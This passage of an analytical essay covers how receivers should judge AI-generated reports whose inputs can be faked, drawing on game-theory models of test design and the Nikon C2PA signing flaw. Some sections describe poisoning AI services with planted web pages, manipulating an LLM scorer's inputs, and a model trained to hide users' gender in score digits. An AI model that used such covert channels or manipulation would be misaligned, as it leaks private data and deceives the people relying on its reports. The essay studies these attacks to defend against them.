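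The attack tried to push the score away from the reference in either direction, so the figures count errors both ways and don't measure how many undeserved points a shopper could buy for $20. Still, Breckenridge and colleagues conclude that the credential is relatively vulnerable to someone with a motive to manipulate it. Shifts of about a point matter most near a cut-off. If a review site required a score of 7, a shopper who deserved a 6 might qualify cheaply, while one who deserved a 3 probably wouldn't.

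The vendor's equivalent of an extra purchase might be a laboratory test of only the product's strongest features. The laboratory's record would be genuine and accurate. The test would cost far more than $20, but a contract may be worth much more than that. Whether the price deters the vendor therefore depends on what approval is worth to it and how strict the buyer's standard is.

### A genuine photograph of a staged scene

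A sensor makes its own record, so a sender who can't tamper with the sensor can only change what it measures. Real sensors sometimes fail to provide even that protection. Nikon added a photo-signing function to its Z6III camera to help people confirm that photographs are authentic. The function follows C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from.

In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the Nikon Z6 III camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. The weakness was in a mode that combines several exposures, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). He later obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

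Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Other verification websites continued to accept the false images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. The recipient of a signed image therefore has to check both that the signature is correct and that the certificate is still valid.

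Nikon can fix a flaw in its camera, but even a sound camera will sign a photograph of a staged accident. The signature would be correct, because the camera did record what was in front of it.

Security tests can be staged too. The vendor could point an attested scanner at a demonstration server with the weak login module switched off, and the scanner would correctly find no flaw there. If the same code can run with the module on or off, matching the hash of the reviewed code to the hash of the running product wouldn't reveal the trick unless the hashes also covered the settings.

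### Making a misleading record more expensive

**Age limits.** Breckenridge and colleagues suggest accepting only records above a minimum age, so that an attacker has to plan ahead. The same rule could apply to web pages. Eight AI services cited the invented concept within a week, so requiring pages to be at least a month old would block the fastest attacks. But a patient vendor can post early, and the rule also excludes accurate recent evidence. This is a serious problem for security reviews, where an old test may have examined a different version of the software. The buyer could set a minimum age for web pages but accept recent laboratory tests.

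**Independent sources.** A vendor that has to influence several unrelated organisations will usually have to pay more. The number of websites is a poor guide to independence, though, as the $14 purchase put one firm's posts on five platforms. Take the earlier rates for a favourable finding, 0.8 if the software is secure and 0.4 if it is insecure. One favourable source raises the buyer's belief from 0.30 to 0.46, which is too low for her to approve, and two independent ones raise it to

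0.3 × 0.8² / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.63.

If five websites repeat one source, her belief should stay at 0.46. A reader who mistook them for five independent sources would put it at 0.93. Someone therefore has to find out who wrote and paid for each source, which the attested pipeline doesn't do.

If several models score the same data separately, misleading data has to mislead all of them. Breckenridge and colleagues propose this but don't test it. The buyer or vendor pays for every extra model, and someone has to decide what happens when the models disagree, as the three reference models often did. The models may also share weaknesses, as Cheng and You's results suggest. Extra models don't help if the data would mislead any careful reader. For example, five models that read the scanner's log from the demonstration server would all conclude that the scanner found no flaw.

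The pipeline can ask the model to explain its score, then publish the explanation. This may make manipulation easier to spot, though it doesn't prevent it. A reader would be suspicious if a high expertise score rested on one gadget bought the day before, or if a security pass rested on a test of a demonstration server.

Explanations put privacy at greater risk than scores do, because they reveal more about the underlying data and give a dishonest model supplier more room to hide private information in the output. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this second risk with scores alone. They trained a model to signal a shopper's gender through the last digit of a score from 0 to 100, while keeping the score within 5 points of the original model's. An observer could identify the gender 55 to 65 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Without the 5-point limit, the observer was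 right at least 97 percent of the time.

They expect stronger attacks to become feasible if the model also writes an explanation. They think the most reliable defence is to remove irrelevant private details before the model reads the data. In a security review, the buyer would have to approve the filter that removes them.

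## How should a receiver judge a report whose inputs can be manipulated at a cost?

A receiver can rely on a plain "pass" if faking one would cost an unqualified sender more than approval is worth. If faking costs less, she can still learn something by raising the passing standard, making the decision partly random, or watching how the sender prepares its inputs. Perez-Richet and Skreta give the closest formal model of her problem.

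### A public test with inputs that cost something to fake

Their main example is car emissions. The regulator's test worked as designed, but manufacturers installed "defeat devices", software that lowered a car's emissions only during testing.

In the model, the sender has a true quality s, which may be positive or negative. The receiver gains s if she approves and nothing if she rejects, so she wants to approve whenever s is at least 0. The sender gains 1 from approval, whatever s is. Everyone knows the test in advance. Before it runs, the sender can secretly present a different quality t, at a cost of

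γc(t | s),

where c grows with the distance between t and s, and γ sets the overall price of faking. Since approval is worth 1, this cost is a fraction or multiple of the value of approval.

| In the model | In the vendor's case | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public test | The attested model, with a prompt that the vendor can't change | Nobody can list the model's verdicts on every possible text |
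| True quality s | How secure the software is | Security has many aspects, not one |
| Presented quality t | The code and documents that the model reads | Texts don't lie on a single scale |
| Cost of faking | The price of staging a test or planting a source | It may not grow with the size of the lie |
| Approve or reject | The buyer's decision | She may also have a middle option, such as a pilot |

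The model's assumption that bigger lies take more effort is the part that fits least well here. A vendor can write a false claim of perfect security as easily as a false claim of adequate security. If every fake takes the same effort, raising the standard doesn't help, because a vendor that fakes at all will fake whatever the standard requires. The model better suits inputs tied to real things, such as laboratory tests, because hiding ten flaws from a laboratory usually takes more work than hiding one.

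### Why the bar should be above the true standard

The best test for the receiver has a bar ŝ and a top approval probability p. It approves a sender who presents t with probability

- p, if t is at or above ŝ
- p − γc(ŝ | t), or zero if that is negative, if t is below ŝ.

A sender below the bar could fake its way up to it, but the extra chance of approval would never be worth more than the cost of faking. When the two are equal, Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the sender does what suits the receiver, so qualified senders below the bar fake their way up and unqualified ones don't. They call the qualified senders' faking "productive falsification" because it helps the receiver approve senders she wants to approve, and they prove that every optimal test relies on it.

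The theorem puts the bar at the highest quality that a sender exactly at the true standard could afford to fake:

ŝ = the largest t for which γc(t | 0) ≤ 1.

It sets p to 1 unless faking costs very little. The proof needs two conditions on costs. First, faking from the true standard to the top of the scale must cost at least as much as faking from there to the bottom, or at least as much as approval is worth. Second, one large upward fake must cost no more than two smaller ones that add up to it.

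Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and faking costs twice the distance between true and presented quality. Both conditions hold. The bar is where 2ŝ = 1, so ŝ = 0.5. It is enough for the receiver to approve anyone who presents at least 0.5 and reject everyone else.

| True quality s | Share of senders | Cost of reaching the bar | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 25% | 0 | The sender passes without faking |
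| 0 to 0.5 | 25% | 1 − 2s, at most 1 | The sender pays and passes |
| −1 to 0 | 50% | 1 − 2s, more than 1 | The sender doesn't pay and fails |

A sender with quality 0.2 gives up 0.6 to get an approval worth 1. A sender with quality −0.1 would have to give up 1.2, so it would lose 0.2 by faking. The receiver approves exactly the senders she would approve if she knew their true quality, and her average gain is 0.25.

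If she had set the bar at the true standard of 0, every sender above −0.5 would have passed. A third of those she approved would have been unqualified, and her average gain would have fallen to 0.19. *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, a 2024 computer science paper, has a result in the same direction: if the cost of faking equals the distance, an evaluator can only lose by setting the bar below the true standard.

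This accuracy requires qualified senders between 0 and 0.5 to spend, on average, half the value of approval just to show that they are qualified.

### What the receiver loses when faking is cheap

Now suppose faking costs only half the distance. Even the worst sender can reach the top of the scale at a cost of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is what approval is worth, so no fixed bar can keep anyone out.

In the theorem's solution, the receiver sets the bar at 1 and approves senders below it some of the time. A sender who presents t is approved with probability 0.5 + 0.5t. A sender whose true quality is −0.4 therefore has a 30 percent chance of approval without faking. Faking its way to the bar would add 70 percentage points and cost 0.7, so it would gain nothing. The receiver accepts some unqualified senders to stop them from passing themselves off as excellent.

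| Cost per unit of distance | Bar | Unqualified senders who win approval | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | None | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | None | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 63% | 0.10 |
| 0 | No useful test | – | 0 |

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a vendor's software is secure, and would reject it without a report. If faking a pass is cheap, she has to turn away some secure software to deter faking. For example, if faking always works and costs 40 percent of what approval is worth, her best rule is to approve only 40 percent of the products that pass. A vendor with insecure software then has no reason to fake, because the cost equals the expected gain. The buyer is right 82 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if she ignores the report.

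She has to commit to this rule beforehand, for instance by building the chance into the measured software. Otherwise, once she knew that only secure products passed, she would approve every pass, and vendors would start faking again. They would end up faking passes for three in seven insecure products, which is enough to make the report worthless to her even though faking costs money.

### What the receiver gains by seeing the manipulation

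When faking is free, the receiver can learn something only if she can observe how often the sender presents bad quality as good. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that she can then discount the results accordingly.

Seeing how often the vendor fakes reports is not enough by itself to protect the buyer. Suppose faking is free and the buyer can't tell which reports are fake. With a plain pass/fail test, the vendor fakes a pass for exactly 3/7 of its insecure products. This recreates the vendor's ideal test from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, so the buyer gains nothing.

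A third grade solves the problem. The table applies the paper's three-grade test to the vendor's case.

| The inputs show | Strong pass | Weak pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure software | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Insecure software | 0 | 1/7 | 6/7 |

If the vendor is honest, a weak pass is equally likely to come from secure software (0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1) and insecure software (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1). The buyer then believes the software is secure with probability 0.5, which is just enough to approve. The vendor gets approval with probability 0.4, half of it from strong passes and half from weak ones.

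Any faking makes weak passes slightly less convincing, so the buyer stops accepting them and the vendor loses 0.2. The most the vendor can regain through fake strong passes is also 0.2, because if it faked more, she would stop accepting strong passes too. The vendor therefore has no reason to fake, and the buyer is right 90 percent of the time even though faking is free. The best possible test, which has a continuous range of grades, would raise this to about 93 percent. These figures assume that the vendor can't make secure software look insecure.

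In an attested pipeline, visible prompts and source lists reveal part of the vendor's strategy for turning facts into inputs. For example, the buyer can see a leading question or a search term such as "passed". A public log of the prompts behind all of a vendor's reports would reveal more of this strategy. But neither would reveal a missing test log or a rehearsal on a private copy of the model.

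A buyer who can detect faking in the individual report and bind herself in advance can take the simpler approach of announcing that she will reject any report with signs of manipulation. This leads to perfect decisions in the model, which assumes perfect detection. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect discounting to help when detection is imperfect as well, but they don't prove it.

### Scores that senders learn to game

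Many reports give a score instead of a verdict, so the receiver has to decide how strongly to respond. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that she should commit to responding less than the data seem to justify.

Suppose the buyer sets a vendor's level of access to βx plus a constant, where x is the security score. The score is

x = η + mβg.

Here η is the score the vendor would get without gaming, g is its skill at gaming, and m measures how easy the score is to game. The more access depends on the score, the more vendors game it. If they were all equally skilled, the buyer could subtract the same amount from every score. Because their skills differ, she can't tell whether a high score comes from a secure product or from skilful gaming.

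Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which η and g are unrelated and each have variance 1, and m is 1. Their formula gives the errors below if the buyer corrects for the average amount of gaming.

| How the buyer chooses the weight β | β | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| She assumes that nobody games it | 1 | 1.00 |
| She re-estimates it until it fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
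| She commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A receiver who takes the score at face value does as badly as one who ignores it. Most of the improvement comes from taking gaming into account, and committing in advance to a weight on the score adds a little more. That commitment is hard to keep, because a receiver who looked at data from vendors facing a weight of 0.59 would see reason to raise it to 0.74. As gaming gets easier, the best weight falls towards zero.

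*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends this to scores that combine several features. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than the data justify, to discourage gaming, and gives others more so that it is still right on average. The receiver can do better if she sees only this score. If she also saw the features, she would give the gamed ones their full weight again, and senders would expect this.

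The gain from hiding the inputs can be tiny, so this conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to look at them. In Ball's example with two equally informative features, where senders' ability to game the second varies twice as much, his formulas give an error of 0.377 if the receiver sees both features, 0.376 if she sees only the optimal score, and 0.375 if she can commit to a decision rule. Without gaming, the error would be 0.333. Ball's receiver also learns nothing about how senders distorted the features, whereas a buyer can learn this from a prompt or search term. So the buyer should usually ask for evidence of how the vendor prepared its inputs, and decide in advance how she will respond to the score.

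Some field evidence supports designing scores this way. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) tests a rule that accounts for gaming, using an experiment that mimics the targeting of aid to poor households. According to Ball, this rule did better than one trained without regard to manipulation.

### Several tests, or tests over time

A vendor that must pass more than one test can prepare differently for each. European banks report one safety ratio monthly and another quarterly, and some have temporarily cut their liquid assets before quarter-end to improve the quarterly ratio. Similarly, a software vendor could switch off its weak login module for the security review and switch it back on for the feature review.

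*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) studies a receiver who must never approve an unqualified sender and wants to approve as many qualified ones as possible. If senders can only fake their qualifications, her best plan is to set tests stricter than her true criteria and give them in a known, fixed order. A random order would make faking harder, but it would also make the stricter tests harder for qualified senders to pass.

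The answer reverses if senders respond by actually improving. The receiver's tests should then match the true criteria and be given all at once, because anyone who passes has become qualified. Stricter tests make sense for a buyer whose vendors prepare by staging demonstrations, but if the vendors prepare by repairing their code, stricter tests only make them spend more than necessary.

She could also put the vendor on trial and test it repeatedly. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, model an employer who can hire, fire or keep testing a worker at a cost. A bad worker can imitate a good one by paying c per unit of time. To learn anything, the employer has to keep her tests mild enough that he doesn't bother:

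λ_G(H − V) + λ_B(V − F) ≤ c.

λ_G is the rate at which good work produces a pass, and λ_B is the rate at which bad work produces a fail. H and F are the worker's payoffs from being hired and fired, and V is the payoff a bad worker expects if the trial continues. The two kinds of test together use up a limited budget.

The employer nearly always devotes her whole budget to looking for one kind of result, either passes or failures. When she doubts the worker, she looks only for failures, because a bad worker who expects to lose the job anyway has little reason to avoid them. She looks only for passes when she is fairly confident in the worker. In the paper's numerical example, with c = 1.6, she switches when she believes there is about a 34 percent chance that the worker is good. If c were 1 or less, imitation would be so easy that she would do better to decide at once.

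In the model, a trial that starts always ends in the right decision, though possibly after a long wait. This result requires every pass or fail to be conclusive, and an AI review is not. Cetemen and Dilmé show that the employer gains nothing by adding errors on purpose, but they don't cover tests with unavoidable errors. The model therefore supports varying what the buyer looks for more than relying on repeated AI verdicts.

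### Choosing the prompt and the bar

In all of these models, the person who designs the test wants the receiver to decide well. This is another reason for the buyer or an industry body to write the prompt, and to finalize it before the vendor chooses its inputs.

Publishing that prompt need not do much harm. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure invites gaming only under narrow conditions. People must be able to change what the rule measures easily enough, and doing so must improve their result without making them more eligible. A prompt that tells the model to try a list of known attacks on the code is fairly safe to publish, since the easiest way to prepare may be to fix the code. It is riskier to publish a prompt that asks whether the documentation seems thorough, since the sender could make it seem thorough without improving the code.

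Keeping the scoring rule secret would also protect the buyer less than she might hope. In *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 advised simulated applicants on how to raise their scores. The models never saw the exact scoring rule, but in most settings the applicants gained about as much as they would have from the theoretical best response.

To set the bar, the buyer needs to estimate what faking costs. She could hire testers to obtain an undeserved pass and compare their bill with the value of the contract. If the contract doubles in value, faking costs half as much relative to that value. In the earlier example, this relative cost falls from 2 to 1 per unit of distance, so the bar has to rise from 0.5 to 1.

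A moderate error in estimating the cost of faking does limited damage. If the receiver sets the bar at 0.5 but the true cost is 1.5, senders as low as −0.17 get through, and her average gain falls only from 0.250 to 0.243. If the true cost is 4, she wrongly rejects senders between 0 and 0.25, and her average gain is 0.234. Both gains are higher than she would get by leaving the bar at the true standard when faking costs 2.

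### When to disregard the report

Suppose a vendor can reliably get a pass by staging a laboratory test the buyer can't see is staged. Staging costs $5,000 and the contract is worth $100,000 to the vendor, so faking costs 5 percent of the value of approval. If the buyer commits to the best rule for approving passes at random, she can approve only one in twenty, and she is right 71.5 percent of the time. If she can't commit to such a rule, she is right 70 percent of the time, the same as with no report.

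She should then decide as she would have without the report, which for this buyer means rejecting the software. A buyer who already thought the software was probably secure would still approve it, but the pass should not make her more confident. The same report could still be useful for a $4,000 contract, because no vendor would spend $5,000 to win it.
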